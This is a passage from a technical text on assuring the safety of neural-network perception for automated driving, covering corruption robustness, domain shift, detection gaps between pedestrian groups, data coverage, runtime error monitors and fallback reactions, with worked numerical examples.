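In a separate comparison on the 100-class photographs, *Puzzle Mix* (2020) reports that AugMix reduced the error on corrupted images from 49.1% to 32.2% and the error on clean images from 21.1% to 20.5%. The consistency penalty slows training because the network must process three images instead of one. *AugMax* (2021), a successor, selects mixtures that are difficult for the network instead of relying on chance alone.

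These results come from classifiers, and a pedestrian detector needs a modified version of the augmentation. Rotating or shifting a photograph of a dog leaves the label "dog" correct, but the same operation moves a pedestrian out of her bounding box, and blending the shifted copy with the original shows her twice. Developers can restrict the operations to changes in colour and contrast, but they must then measure the benefit again.

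For lidar, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, trained detectors on both clean and corrupted scans. They paired each clean scan with a copy altered by simulated rain, snow, noise or a change in the number of points. Seven existing detectors processed both versions, and the change in their combined output gave each pair a sensitivity score:

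u = average change in confidence + average loss of box overlap + 0.5 × share of unmatched detections

The new detector then trained on all the scans in order from least to most sensitive. Across two datasets, two detector designs and three object classes, average precision on corrupted scans rose by a mean of 4.03 points. The researchers also made the networks smaller, which reduced the average processing time by 14.4%.

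The score can underrate the worst scans, treating one in which every car disappears as easier than one in which most cars are still detected. Suppose the seven detectors together find four cars in a clean scan and three of them in snow, with an average confidence change of 0.2 and an average overlap of 0.8. The score is 0.2 + (1 − 0.8) + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.525. If the snow hides all four cars, no matched boxes remain, so the formula sets the first two terms to zero and the score falls to 0.5.

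### Synthetic and real bad weather

A detector that is robust in synthetic fog may still fail in real fog. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested how closely performance under synthetic corruptions matches performance under real ones. They used networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, to classify every pixel of an image. They measured each network's mean IoU on Cityscapes images with synthetic corruptions of severity 3, and on real photographs of similar places in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

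| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average of all conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, and that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather. The results support this for a rough ranking of networks but not for fog, where a correlation of 0.35 means that the synthetic results account for only about 12% of the variation in the real ones. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images brighter.

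Even a perfect correlation would not show how well a network works in real fog. If every network lost 10 points in synthetic fog and 40 in real fog, the correlation would be 1, but a developer who relied on the synthetic test would badly underestimate the loss in real fog.

Visual realism is also a poor guide to how well synthetic data predicts real results. The synthetic snow gave the best predictions, although it looks different from real snow. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) notes that researchers have no widely accepted measure of how realistic synthetic fog is. Participants in the study compared 20 images and preferred the study's new fog to that of an older dataset, especially in distant regions and the sky. Their preference does not show that a detector responds to the new fog as it would to real fog, so the study also measured detection performance.

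A team can use synthetic fog to find a weakness cheaply, but it needs recordings from real fog to show that a fix worked. These recordings can be expensive to collect because the relevant scenes are rare. In the CUBICS experiment, 10,000 driving images contained only 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk.

### A new city, season or camera

Corruption tests alter the image but leave the city, season and camera the same. Clothing, road markings, vehicles and street furniture can all change together when a car moves to another city. A different camera can cause problems even on the same street. With a focal length of 700 pixels instead of 1,000, an adult 60 metres away is 21 pixels tall instead of 30. Abrecht and colleagues point out that an ageing sensor can also change the data.

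To measure how a change of city affects a detector, a team trains it on recordings from several cities and tests it on a city kept out of the training data. The team can do the same with a season or a camera. A random split of the images cannot replace this test, because every city then appears in both the training and test data.

The effect of a change from day to night can vary considerably between detectors. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested four general object detectors and four pedestrian detectors, all publicly available, on street scenes from Europe and the United States. The table gives the average miss rates for adults, calculated from the paper's results.

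| Detectors | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| General | 8.1% | 12.7% |
| Pedestrian-specific | 29.5% | 62.7% |

The pedestrian-specific detectors may have learned from a narrower range of scenes, but Li and colleagues compared already trained networks and did not vary the training data. Some of the daytime images also come from different cities, so darkness may not explain the whole increase. The study does not count false positives, and the general detectors may find more people partly because they report more boxes. The increase from day to night within each group is therefore more informative than the difference between the groups.

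The usual remedy is to label recordings from the new domain and train the detector on them together with the old data. The developers then have to repeat the tests in the original domain too, because retraining changes the weights the detector uses to detect pedestrians there. If the detector still performs too poorly in the new domain, they can exclude that domain from the ODD.

### The search for systematic blind spots

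Visual-analytics software helps people find weaknesses that do not match any condition on the developers' list by linking each result to the image it came from. In one example, developers examined a pedestrian detector that classifies individual pixels. They plotted each pedestrian's height in the image against the IoU between the predicted and labelled areas. Taller pedestrians generally had a higher IoU, but some tall ones had a low IoU. The developers selected those points, opened the images and found that several showed people on bicycles, so they hypothesized that the network detects cyclists poorly.

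The low scores could also come from the labels. If the annotators outlined the rider and bicycle together, and the network correctly marked only the rider, who fills 60% of that area, the IoU is only 0.6 even though the network missed no cyclists. To test the hypothesis, the team needs to check the labels, collect new images of cyclists and compare their miss rate with that of pedestrians of the same height in pixels. If the network still misses cyclists more often, the team can add more of them to the training data.

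The new images also protect against coincidences. If the detector works equally well for all groups, a team that compares 200 of them at a significance level of 5% can still expect about ten to show a significant difference by chance.

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) automated part of the search for conditions that limit their lidar detector's performance. They started with their earlier Bayesian network of known conditions. If the network gives a fully visible car a 2% probability of being missed and the detector misses it, the known conditions do not explain the miss well.

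The software gives each object a p-value, the share of outcomes in the training data that are at least as improbable as the outcome for that object. It selects a scene for review if more than 5% of its objects have a p-value below a chosen level, such as 5%. Experts then look for a condition that the network omits, such as dense traffic or cars loaded on a trailer. They add it to the network and repeat the calculation. If the software now selects fewer scenes, the new condition probably explains some of the misses. Some of the selected scenes turn out to contain labelling errors instead.

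This method still requires much expert work. The software selects a five-object scene if even one outcome is improbable. If such outcomes were independent and affected 5% of objects, it would select about 23% of these scenes by chance alone. The team also has to label each proposed condition throughout the dataset before testing it.

### Detection gaps between groups of people

Developers can also look for weaknesses by comparing how well a system detects different groups of pedestrians. Li and colleagues labelled 20,115 people as adults or children and found a large gap between the two groups.

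| Detector and condition | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight detectors | 23.8% | 43.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, all images | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, night | 7.3% | 33.8% |

The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The estimates for night are less certain because, judging by the percentages, only 71 children appeared in the night images. For Faster R-CNN, one of the better detectors in the test, the 95% interval is about 24% to 45%.

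Children may be harder to detect than adults because they are smaller. Li and colleagues found that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, but they did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels. That comparison would help a developer choose a remedy. If detectors miss children and adults of equal pixel height equally often, the car needs a higher-resolution camera, but if they still miss children more often, the training data probably contain too few children.

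The test also left out the most difficult distances. It included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion. With the camera in the earlier example, a child 1 metre tall reaches 50 pixels only within 20 metres. A car at 54 km/h needs 22.5 metres to stop under firm braking, so it would have to detect the child before she was large enough in the image to be included in this test.

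The evidence on skin tone is weaker and has changed. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) was an early study of whether pedestrian detectors work equally well for people with different skin tones. A King's College London press release about later work by Li and colleagues, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, reported that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned people. The current version of their paper no longer supports this. It reports average miss rates of 30.2% for light-skinned people and 29.7% for dark-skinned people, a difference that is not significant. Only three of the eight detectors show a significant difference, and all three miss light-skinned people more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points.

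*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) also found no significant skin-tone bias in the newer detector YOLO11, whose recall was higher for darker skin. However, that test used general photographs instead of driving scenes, and Li and colleagues had only 789 labelled people with dark skin, all from one dataset. These results therefore cannot replace a manufacturer's test of its own detector.

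Small average differences between groups can also hide larger ones under particular conditions. Li and colleagues found that detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate by day (17.2% and 17.3%), but missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women at night. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to pose and occlusion, including which body parts are hidden.

*InsightBoard* (2026) adds comparisons between groups to TensorBoard, a program for monitoring training, so that developers can notice a gap before training ends. The comparisons depend on the labels, though, and in the pilot data, skin tone was unknown for nearly two-thirds of the people.

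One remedy is to give errors on children more weight. Abrecht and colleagues explain that training typically counts every example equally, but developers can give severe cases more weight or show them to the network more often. Children make up 3% of the people in the age comparison. In a training set with the same proportion, showing each child ten times would raise their share to about 23%. But the extra copies would add no new clothing or poses, so the network might memorise those children without getting better at detecting others.

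### From the ODD to a data specification

New recordings are more useful if the team knows what is missing from its data. The team can work this out by turning each condition in the ODD and the safety contract into a requirement on the dataset. The following example uses the earlier contract for pedestrians.

| Element | Requirement on the data |
|---|---|
| At least 1 metre tall | Children, adults and wheelchair users |
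| Up to 60 metres ahead | People at 0–20, 20–40 and 40–60 metres |
| At least half visible | Occlusion of 0–25% and 25–50% |
| Daylight or street lighting | Day, dusk and lit streets at night |

These requirements produce 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 combinations. To estimate a recall of about 95% to within 3 percentage points, the team needs roughly 200 independent people in each combination, or about 11,000 in total. Adding three kinds of weather and four kinds of road raises the totals to 648 combinations and about 130,000 people.

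To keep the number of combinations manageable, teams often require only that every pair of conditions appears somewhere in the data. The earlier example of ten characteristics with three values each has 59,049 complete combinations but only 405 pairs. Each image contains 45 pairs, so fewer than 20 well-chosen images can cover them all. Such a dataset may include children at dusk, half-hidden children and half-hidden people at dusk, but no half-hidden child at dusk.

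Pair coverage also depends on which conditions are listed. Sahu and Carlan found that their railway data covered 712 of 714 pairs, even though the weather labels did not include fog. When they added synthetic fog, mean IoU fell by almost 14 points. Pair coverage also does not measure how evenly images are spread across pairs, because one image is enough to cover a pair.

Abrecht and colleagues argue that an ODD can only be a coarse description, since the possible combinations of colours, textures and lighting are practically infinite. They recommend using it to plan where and when to record, and relying on varied real-world recordings to capture the details it omits.

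Random driving collects rare combinations slowly. In the earlier simulation example, one encounter in 10,000 involved a child stepping out between parked cars at dusk. At one encounter every 50 kilometres, recording 200 such cases would take about 100 million kilometres. A team that records near schools at dusk would find children in similar surroundings much sooner. It could also stage the scene on a test track, but it would then have many images of a few dummies against the same background.

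Synthetic images can fill a gap in the data when developers know each element of a scene and only the combination is rare. For example, they can render children of many sizes between different parked cars at dusk. Developers cannot use this method to discover things they have not thought of, as was once the case with electric scooters. A detector may also learn features that exist only in rendered images, so developers have to test it on real recordings.

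Synthetic images made to increase coverage may also be irrelevant to driving. Sahu and Carlan altered pictures of stop signs to produce patterns of neuron activity that were missing from their test data. The network then missed 98.3% of the signs. They caution that developers should check whether such artificial inputs could occur in the ODD.

### Evidence workstreams

A machine-learning specialist may know how to make a detector more robust but not which errors endanger people. Evidence workstreams bring the necessary specialists together to choose a remedy and prove its effect. They have four roles:

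- The method developer implements the remedy, states what data it needs and defines how to measure its effect.
- The data engineer builds the dataset and checks whether it covers the relevant conditions.
- The test engineer specifies the effectiveness test.
- The safety engineer checks that the remedy and its test results are valid evidence for the safety argument.

The method developer and the safety engineer maintain a catalogue of measures and rank the options for each weakness. In *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, Schwalbe (2023) shows how a team could organise such a catalogue by the safety concern each measure addresses, the part of the system it changes and the stage at which developers apply it. For poor detection of cyclists, the catalogue might list new training images, a higher weight for cyclists and a comparison with lidar during driving.

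The team designs the effectiveness test before it implements the chosen measures. Suppose it sets aside 400 new images, each showing a different cyclist. The old detector misses 120 of them and the retrained one misses 90. The retrained detector finds 45 cyclists that the old one missed but misses 15 that the old one found. If retraining had made no difference, these 60 results would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 45 to 15 would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. The improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, provided the cyclists are independent cases. The team should examine the 15 new misses because they may point to another weakness.

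If the measure works well enough, the developers adopt it and the safety engineer can use the result as evidence. If it doesn't, they can improve it, combine it with another or choose a new one from the catalogue. If measures keep failing, they may revise the safety requirements or add a component to the vehicle. Each new attempt also raises the chance that a measure passes by luck, so the team needs fresh test images for the final confirmation.

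Schwalbe lists further conditions for accepting a result as evidence, including that the method measures what the safety argument needs and that the team has applied it correctly. A team may correctly apply a test on synthetic fog and still not measure what the argument needs, because the argument concerns real fog.

### When a remedy makes something else worse

Reducing one weakness in a perception model can increase the total number of misses. Suppose a fleet has 50,000 encounters with cyclists and 950,000 with pedestrians. Retraining reduces the miss rate for cyclists from 2% to 0.8%, which prevents 600 misses. If it also raises the miss rate for pedestrians from 1% to 1.1%, it causes 950 new ones. A test that included only cyclists would show the improvement but not the net increase of 350 misses.

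Other remedies involve similar trade-offs. Hendrycks and colleagues note that adversarial training substantially reduces accuracy on clean images and can make training take about ten times as long. Cutout can improve accuracy on clean images, but in their comparison it slightly increased the error on corrupted ones. Many techniques that improve robustness also worsen a network's uncertainty estimates, which weakens any mechanism that relies on those estimates while the car is driving.

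Higher-resolution images could help a detector find children, but they take longer to process. Doubling the width and height of an image quadruples the number of pixels. If the processing time rises in proportion, from 50 to 200 milliseconds, a car at 54 km/h travels another 2.25 metres before it can react. The team has to check whether the detector finds children early enough to make up for the delay.

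A single overall score can hide these effects, but separate targets for each property, as in Burton's formula, can reveal them. The team can also limit how much a remedy may worsen recall for any group, clean-weather performance or processing time, and reject the retrained detector if it exceeds any of these limits. It has to set the limits before it sees the results, as with the choices in a test report.

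## Detecting and containing perception errors while driving

A retrained detector still has weaknesses, including some that nobody has found. Developers therefore add monitors, which are programs that run in the vehicle alongside the perception stack and raise an alarm when they detect signs of a perception error. The vehicle then reacts, for example by slowing down. A monitor helps only if its alarm leaves the vehicle enough time to react, and too many false alarms can cause accidents.

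### Four conditions a monitor can test for

A monitor can test whether the vehicle is outside its ODD, whether the input is unlike the training data, whether the model is uncertain, or whether the output is wrong. A wrong output is what endangers people, but it is the hardest of these to test for because the vehicle has no correct answer for comparison. Many monitors therefore test for one of the other conditions and treat it as a warning sign. Each condition can occur without the others, as these invented cases show:

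| Situation | Outside ODD | Unlike training data | Model uncertain | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car approved only for daylight drives on after sunset, and its detector, which also learned from night images, finds everyone | Yes | No | No | No |
| A person in a dinosaur suit receives a correct box with a score of 0.95 | No | Yes | No | No |
| A distant figure could be walking or cycling, and the network correctly chooses "pedestrian" with a score of 0.55 | No | No | Yes | No |
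| The detector misses a person in a dark coat in front of a dark wall, although the training data contain many such scenes | No | No | No | Yes |

Experiments confirm that detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting wrong outputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened small photographs in steps. Their network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% after moderate brightening and 37.9% after the strongest. No step clearly marks where the images stop resembling the training data, and if a monitor rejected all the moderately brightened images, about four in five of the rejected outputs would be correct. The network also misclassified an unaltered picture of a frog, which even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would accept.

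A network can also classify an object with high confidence when its training data contained nothing of that kind. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to tell cars from trucks. Such a network may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog has the features the network uses to tell trucks from cars.

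### Checks on the operating conditions

The software detects that the vehicle is leaving its ODD by comparing measured conditions with fixed limits. It locates the vehicle on a digital map and checks whether the road type is permitted. A rain sensor on the windscreen measures how much light the raindrops scatter, and other sensors measure brightness, outside temperature and speed. If a value stays beyond its limit for a few seconds, the software raises an alarm. The delay keeps a puddle splash from registering as heavy rain.

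Engineers can specify and test these rules like conventional software. A map also shows where a permitted motorway ends kilometres ahead, leaving plenty of time to react. But the rules cover only what the vehicle can measure. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD required clear daylight, but the monitor checked only the aircraft's position and orientation because the dataset contained no weather information.

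Training data can differ considerably from the ODD. In the same study, only 7,868 of the 12,212 available training images (64%) lay within the permitted approach path, and the researchers removed the rest before training. If a team keeps images from outside the path, its network may work well in places where the vehicle is not allowed to operate, and an alarm there is weak evidence that the output is wrong.

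### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest detectors measure properties of the image itself. For the runway system, Dario and colleagues calculated the brightness, saturation, edge content and entropy (how varied the pixel values are) of every training image. Their monitor rejects a new image if any of these values falls in the extreme tails of the training distribution, such as the outermost 1%.

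Other detectors use the network's own calculations. A common anomaly score is

A(x) = 1 − highest class probability for input x

so an image that the network assigns to its best class with a probability of 0.6 scores 0.4. Alternatively, the software records the activations of an inner layer, which form a long list of numbers for each image, and measures how far a new list lies from those of the training images.

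The threshold determines how many normal inputs the monitor rejects along with the unusual ones. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) tested three detectors on four image classifiers. With thresholds strict enough to reject 95% of photographs from an unfamiliar collection, the detectors also rejected 46% to 72% of normal images. One classifier gave such high confidence scores to images of random noise that rejecting 95% of them also meant rejecting at least 97% of the normal images.

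Distances between activations can fail to reveal unfamiliar objects because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to distinguish dogs from cats. When they then tried to detect dogs as unfamiliar, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance level.

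In street scenes, a detector can also score each pixel separately, which could reveal a lost tyre on the road. According to *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), this approach produces many false positives along the edges of ordinary objects, where the network assigns pixels to one side or the other with low confidence.

### Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles

Uncertainty methods measure how much a prediction changes when the model changes slightly. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons. In Monte Carlo dropout, the software keeps doing this in the vehicle:

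1. It runs the same image through the network T times, with different neurons switched off each time.
2. It averages the T predictions to obtain the final probability.
3. It measures how much the predictions disagree, and raises an alarm if the disagreement is too large.

One measure of disagreement uses the entropy H, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally probable:

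disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose the network must decide whether an image region shows a pedestrian. If every run gives a probability of 0.5, the disagreement is zero, which suggests that the image itself is ambiguous. If half the runs give 0.05 and half give 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement is about 0.49 out of a possible 0.69. In that case, the network has probably not learned to classify such images, and more training data might help.

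Repeated runs delay a monitor's estimate. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) cites a monitor for a steering network that needs 128 runs for one estimate. If each run took 20 milliseconds and they ran one after another, the estimate would take 2.6 seconds, during which a car at 54 km/h travels 38 metres. Parallel hardware shortens the delay but adds cost.

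An ensemble replaces the repeated runs with several separately trained networks, often about five, and measures how much they disagree. It needs enough memory and computing power to run all of them. It also does not detect errors that its members share, and the small classifiers in the earlier redundancy experiments often shared errors.

Neither method reliably finds a missed pedestrian. If no network proposes a box for her, the software has no predictions to compare there unless it also evaluates the regions that the detector treats as background.

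### Calibration and conformal prediction

A threshold on confidence scores is easier to justify if the scores match the actual share of correct detections. Networks tend to be overconfident, so that perhaps only 80% of detections with a score of 0.95 are correct. Temperature scaling corrects this after training. For a single class, the network calculates a raw value z, and the software converts it into a score:

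score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Engineers choose the temperature T that makes the scores best fit a separate set of labelled images. With z = 3, the score is 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2.

A temperature above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5 but keeps their order. A false detection that scored higher than a correct one still does, so scaling alone does not help a monitor tell them apart. Calibration also holds only on average, so a score that is accurate overall can be badly wrong in fog. For example, 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 are correct overall if 98% of them come from clear weather, where 81% are correct, and 2% come from fog, where only 31% are.

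Conformal prediction turns a single output into a range that contains the correct value with a chosen probability. Suppose a team wants to know how far a pedestrian may be from the position the detector reports. It takes n labelled pedestrians that were not in the training data, calculates the position error for each and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. To limit the probability of failure to α, it takes the error at rank

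k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

and adds this distance around every position the detector reports. With 999 pedestrians and α = 1%, k is 990. If the 990th error is 0.4 metres, the software extends each box by 0.4 metres.

The guarantee follows from how the errors rank. If the next pedestrian comes from the same conditions as the 999, the detector's error for that pedestrian is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The probability that it falls within the first 990 is therefore at least 99%. This holds for any distribution of errors and any detector, although a poor detector gets a wider range.

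The argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Driving in an unfamiliar city or using a new camera breaks this assumption. Successive frames of the same pedestrian also break it, because their errors are similar. Engineers can reduce this dependence between frames by using one error per encounter, such as the largest.

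Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all conditions. If 2% of pedestrians appear in fog, the software can give the wrong range for half of them and still reach 99% overall. The team can calibrate separately for fog, but it needs enough labelled examples of pedestrians in fog.

Conformal prediction needs as much data as the direct tests described earlier to guarantee extremely small failure probabilities. A limit of one failure in five million encounters requires about five million calibration encounters. With fewer, k in the formula is larger than n, and only an unlimited range has a guarantee. The method also gives no protection when the detector misses a person, because there is no box to put a range around. Conformal prediction is therefore more useful for position errors of a few decimetres than for rare misses. Dario and colleagues cite applications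 to railway signals and runways.

### Plausibility checks over time and across sensors

A plausibility check compares perception outputs with physical limits or with each other. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a box labelled "pedestrian" that is 17 pixels high at a distance of 10 metres would correspond to a person 17 centimetres tall, so the class or the distance must be wrong. A pedestrian whose position changes by 3 metres in a tenth of a second would be moving at 108 km/h.

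Checking detections over time can also reveal some missed objects. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a rule for a camera-based pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator. Once the detector finds a pedestrian within 30 metres, it must keep detecting them with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while they remain in that area. In one run, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. A monitor checking this rule raised an alarm because the pedestrian had disappeared from the detections without leaving the area.

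In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. With so few failures, the 95% interval for the share it catches is 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang also counted a run as a failure when the detector broke the rule that the monitor enforces, so a high share is unsurprising. In one failure that the monitor caught, the detector's confidence only dropped to 0.6 for three frames. In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had misclassified the pedestrian with high confidence, for example as a "statue".

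The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs, which puts the true rate below 3.6% per run at 95% confidence. If each run lasted one minute, that bound would still allow about two false alarms per hour. A rule of this type applies only after a first detection, so it cannot help someone the detector never finds.

A second sensor can fill that gap if the monitor raises an alarm whenever a human-sized lidar cluster in the lane has no matching camera box. Steam and spray also produce clusters, so engineers may require the cluster to persist for several frames before raising the alarm. This removes some false alarms but delays the warning about a real person.

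### Alarms compared with actual errors

The runway study by Dario and colleagues allows a comparison of the kinds of monitor on the same 2,212 test images. An image counts as wrong if the network misses the runway or reports a false one, where a correct detection must meet a strict minimum IoU of 0.7. The model monitor compares the network's activations with those it produced for correct detections during training. The last column is calculated from the published results.

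| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of rejected images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20.2% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 15.6% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 15.0% | 16.1% | 21% |
| Model | 4.0% | 6.6% | 16.2% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 10.5% | 24% |

Together, the monitors removed about half of the wrong outputs, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have removed about 41% of the errors. About 20% of randomly rejected images would have wrong outputs, so the ODD and unfamiliar-input monitors were hardly better than chance at finding errors in this test.

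The unfamiliar-input monitor did better when the researchers corrupted the images. In the strongest fog, it rejected 96% of the wrong outputs, but also most of the correct ones. But with a medium "frosted" blur, the network's error rate nearly doubled and the monitor caught only 16% of the errors, presumably because this blur barely changed the four image properties the monitor measures.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested monitors on missed people, the error that matters most for pedestrians. They ran a detector on 2,693 everyday photographs of people and set each monitor to reject about 5% of the photographs in which the detector had found everyone.

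| Monitor | AUROC for photographs with a missed person | Recall in the accepted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.3% |
| Three out-of-distribution detectors | 0.525 to 0.543 | 65.1% to 65.5% |
| Monitor trained on the detector's misses | 0.929 | 84.5% |

The out-of-distribution detectors were almost useless here because most misses occurred in ordinary photographs. The trained monitor compares the person detector's activations with the output of DINO, a general-purpose image model. It learns to make the two representations similar when the detector finds everyone, and a large difference between them triggers the alarm. The monitor was less effective on photographs of bad weather, where it raised recall from 66.1% to 71.4%. Part of the gain may come from rejecting crowded photographs, in which the detector is more likely to miss at least one person.

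The results are weaker on driving data. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a lidar detector on nuScenes, the driving dataset used in several earlier studies. Their monitor reduces the activations of two inner layers to simple statistics, such as the mean and maximum, and a small network processes these over four frames. The monitor has to identify frames in which the detector misses a road user up to 50 metres ahead and within 5.5 metres to either side. The detector missed at least one such road user in 918 of the 6,019 test frames, or 15%.

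The AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a monitor that used only one frame. A monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score reached 0.436, which is worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a miss tend to contain more objects and therefore more high scores. The recordings have two labelled frames per second, so one can convert the published rates into false alarms per hour.

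| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Other frames it flags | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 1,460 |
| 80% | 50.2% | 3,060 |
| 95% | 75.9% | 4,630 |

Many of these alarms would be consecutive and count as a single event for the driver or planner. Even so, at the 95% setting the alarm would be on for most of the drive, and only 18% of the flagged frames would contain a miss. The study covers one detector and counts position errors of more than 3 metres as misses. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend the monitor as an additional signal in a larger safety system and do not consider it reliable enough to raise alarms by itself.

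### The errors that remain

The benefit of a monitor follows from one relation:

remaining dangerous errors = dangerous model errors × (1 − share caught in time)

An error counts as caught in time only if the monitor flags it while the vehicle can still react safely. The share of errors caught in time is therefore the share the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of flagged errors that it flags early enough.

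The time between a perception error and a crash can be short. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, a monitor that detects the first miss leaves 1.4 seconds to respond, but one that reacts only when the tracker drops the vehicle leaves half a second. A late alarm can still reduce the harm. A car travelling at 54 km/h that starts braking firmly 15 metres before a pedestrian will still hit them, but at about 31 km/h.

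The rates in this example are invented. The car travels at 50 km/h and has one pedestrian encounter every 50 kilometres, or one per hour. The monitor makes one decision per second.

| Quantity | Assumption | Result per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians without a monitor | 1 in 100,000 encounters | 1 |
| Misses flagged | 95% | 0.95 |
| Misses flagged in time | 90% of those flagged | 0.855 |
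| **Remaining misses** | | **0.145** |
| **False alarms** | 0.1% of decisions | **360,000** |

The remaining rate is about one miss in 690,000 encounters, still seven times the earlier limit of one in five million. To meet the limit, the monitor would have to catch 98% of misses in time. It could not do so even if it flagged every miss, because one flag in ten comes too late.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% means 3.6 false alarms per hour and, because real misses are so rare, more than 400,000 for every pedestrian the monitor saves. Limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 hours requires a rate of no more than one in 3.6 million decisions.

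The harm from false alarms depends on how the car reacts. If each false alarm triggers an emergency stop, and one stop in 100,000 causes a serious collision, the monitor causes 3.6 serious collisions for every 0.855 misses it catches. If the car only slows down gently, and one slowdown in ten million causes a serious collision, the number of collisions falls to 0.036.

A team also has to show what share of perception misses the monitor catches in time. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 98%, the team needs about 150 misses, all of them caught. As with redundant channels, collecting that many in normal driving would take as many encounters as testing the complete stack directly. The team therefore has to provoke misses in simulation or on a test track and justify the assumption that the monitor works equally well on misses that occur in traffic.

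### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

Slowing down is the mildest reaction. At a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, slowing from 54 to 36 km/h shortens the stopping distance from 22.5 to 10 metres and gives the detector more frames in which to detect a person. Slowing down suits alarms about lasting conditions, such as thickening fog. On a motorway, however, a car much slower than the traffic behind it may be hit from the rear.

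The planner can also widen its margins by keeping a longer gap to the vehicle ahead or passing pedestrians at a greater distance. It can base the extra margin on a range from conformal prediction. But if the software extends the bounding boxes of two parked cars by 0.4 metres each, a gap of 2.6 metres between them shrinks to 1.8, and a car 1.9 metres wide will not drive through. Moving sideways can also bring the car closer to a cyclist whom the same faulty detector has missed.

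At level 3, the system can ask the driver to take over. If the driver needs ten seconds to put down a phone and understand the scene, a car at 60 km/h travels 167 metres in that time. A handover therefore suits only changes that the car can detect well in advance, such as the end of a permitted road or approaching rain. Until the driver responds, the system has to keep driving with the perception that triggered the request, and if the driver does not respond, it has to stop the car itself.

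A level 4 vehicle has to carry out the fallback alone, usually by stopping. Stopping in the lane is simple but exposes the car to traffic from behind and may block an ambulance. Pulling over avoids this, but the car needs perception to find a free space at the roadside. The robotaxi described earlier was pulling over when it dragged a pedestrian underneath it. Yang and Wang list switching to a second AI model or a simpler backup controller as an alternative to stopping. Such a backup can also steer the car to the roadside if it has its own view of the surroundings.

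Developers can reduce these risks by matching the reaction to the strength of the evidence. A slightly raised anomaly score might only make the car ease off the accelerator, while a human-sized lidar cluster in the lane justifies hard braking even without a camera detection. Developers also have to consider the whole fleet, because all its cars run the same monitor. If fog pushes the score over the threshold, dozens of cars may stop on the same roads within minutes, when other drivers can hardly see them.

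## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

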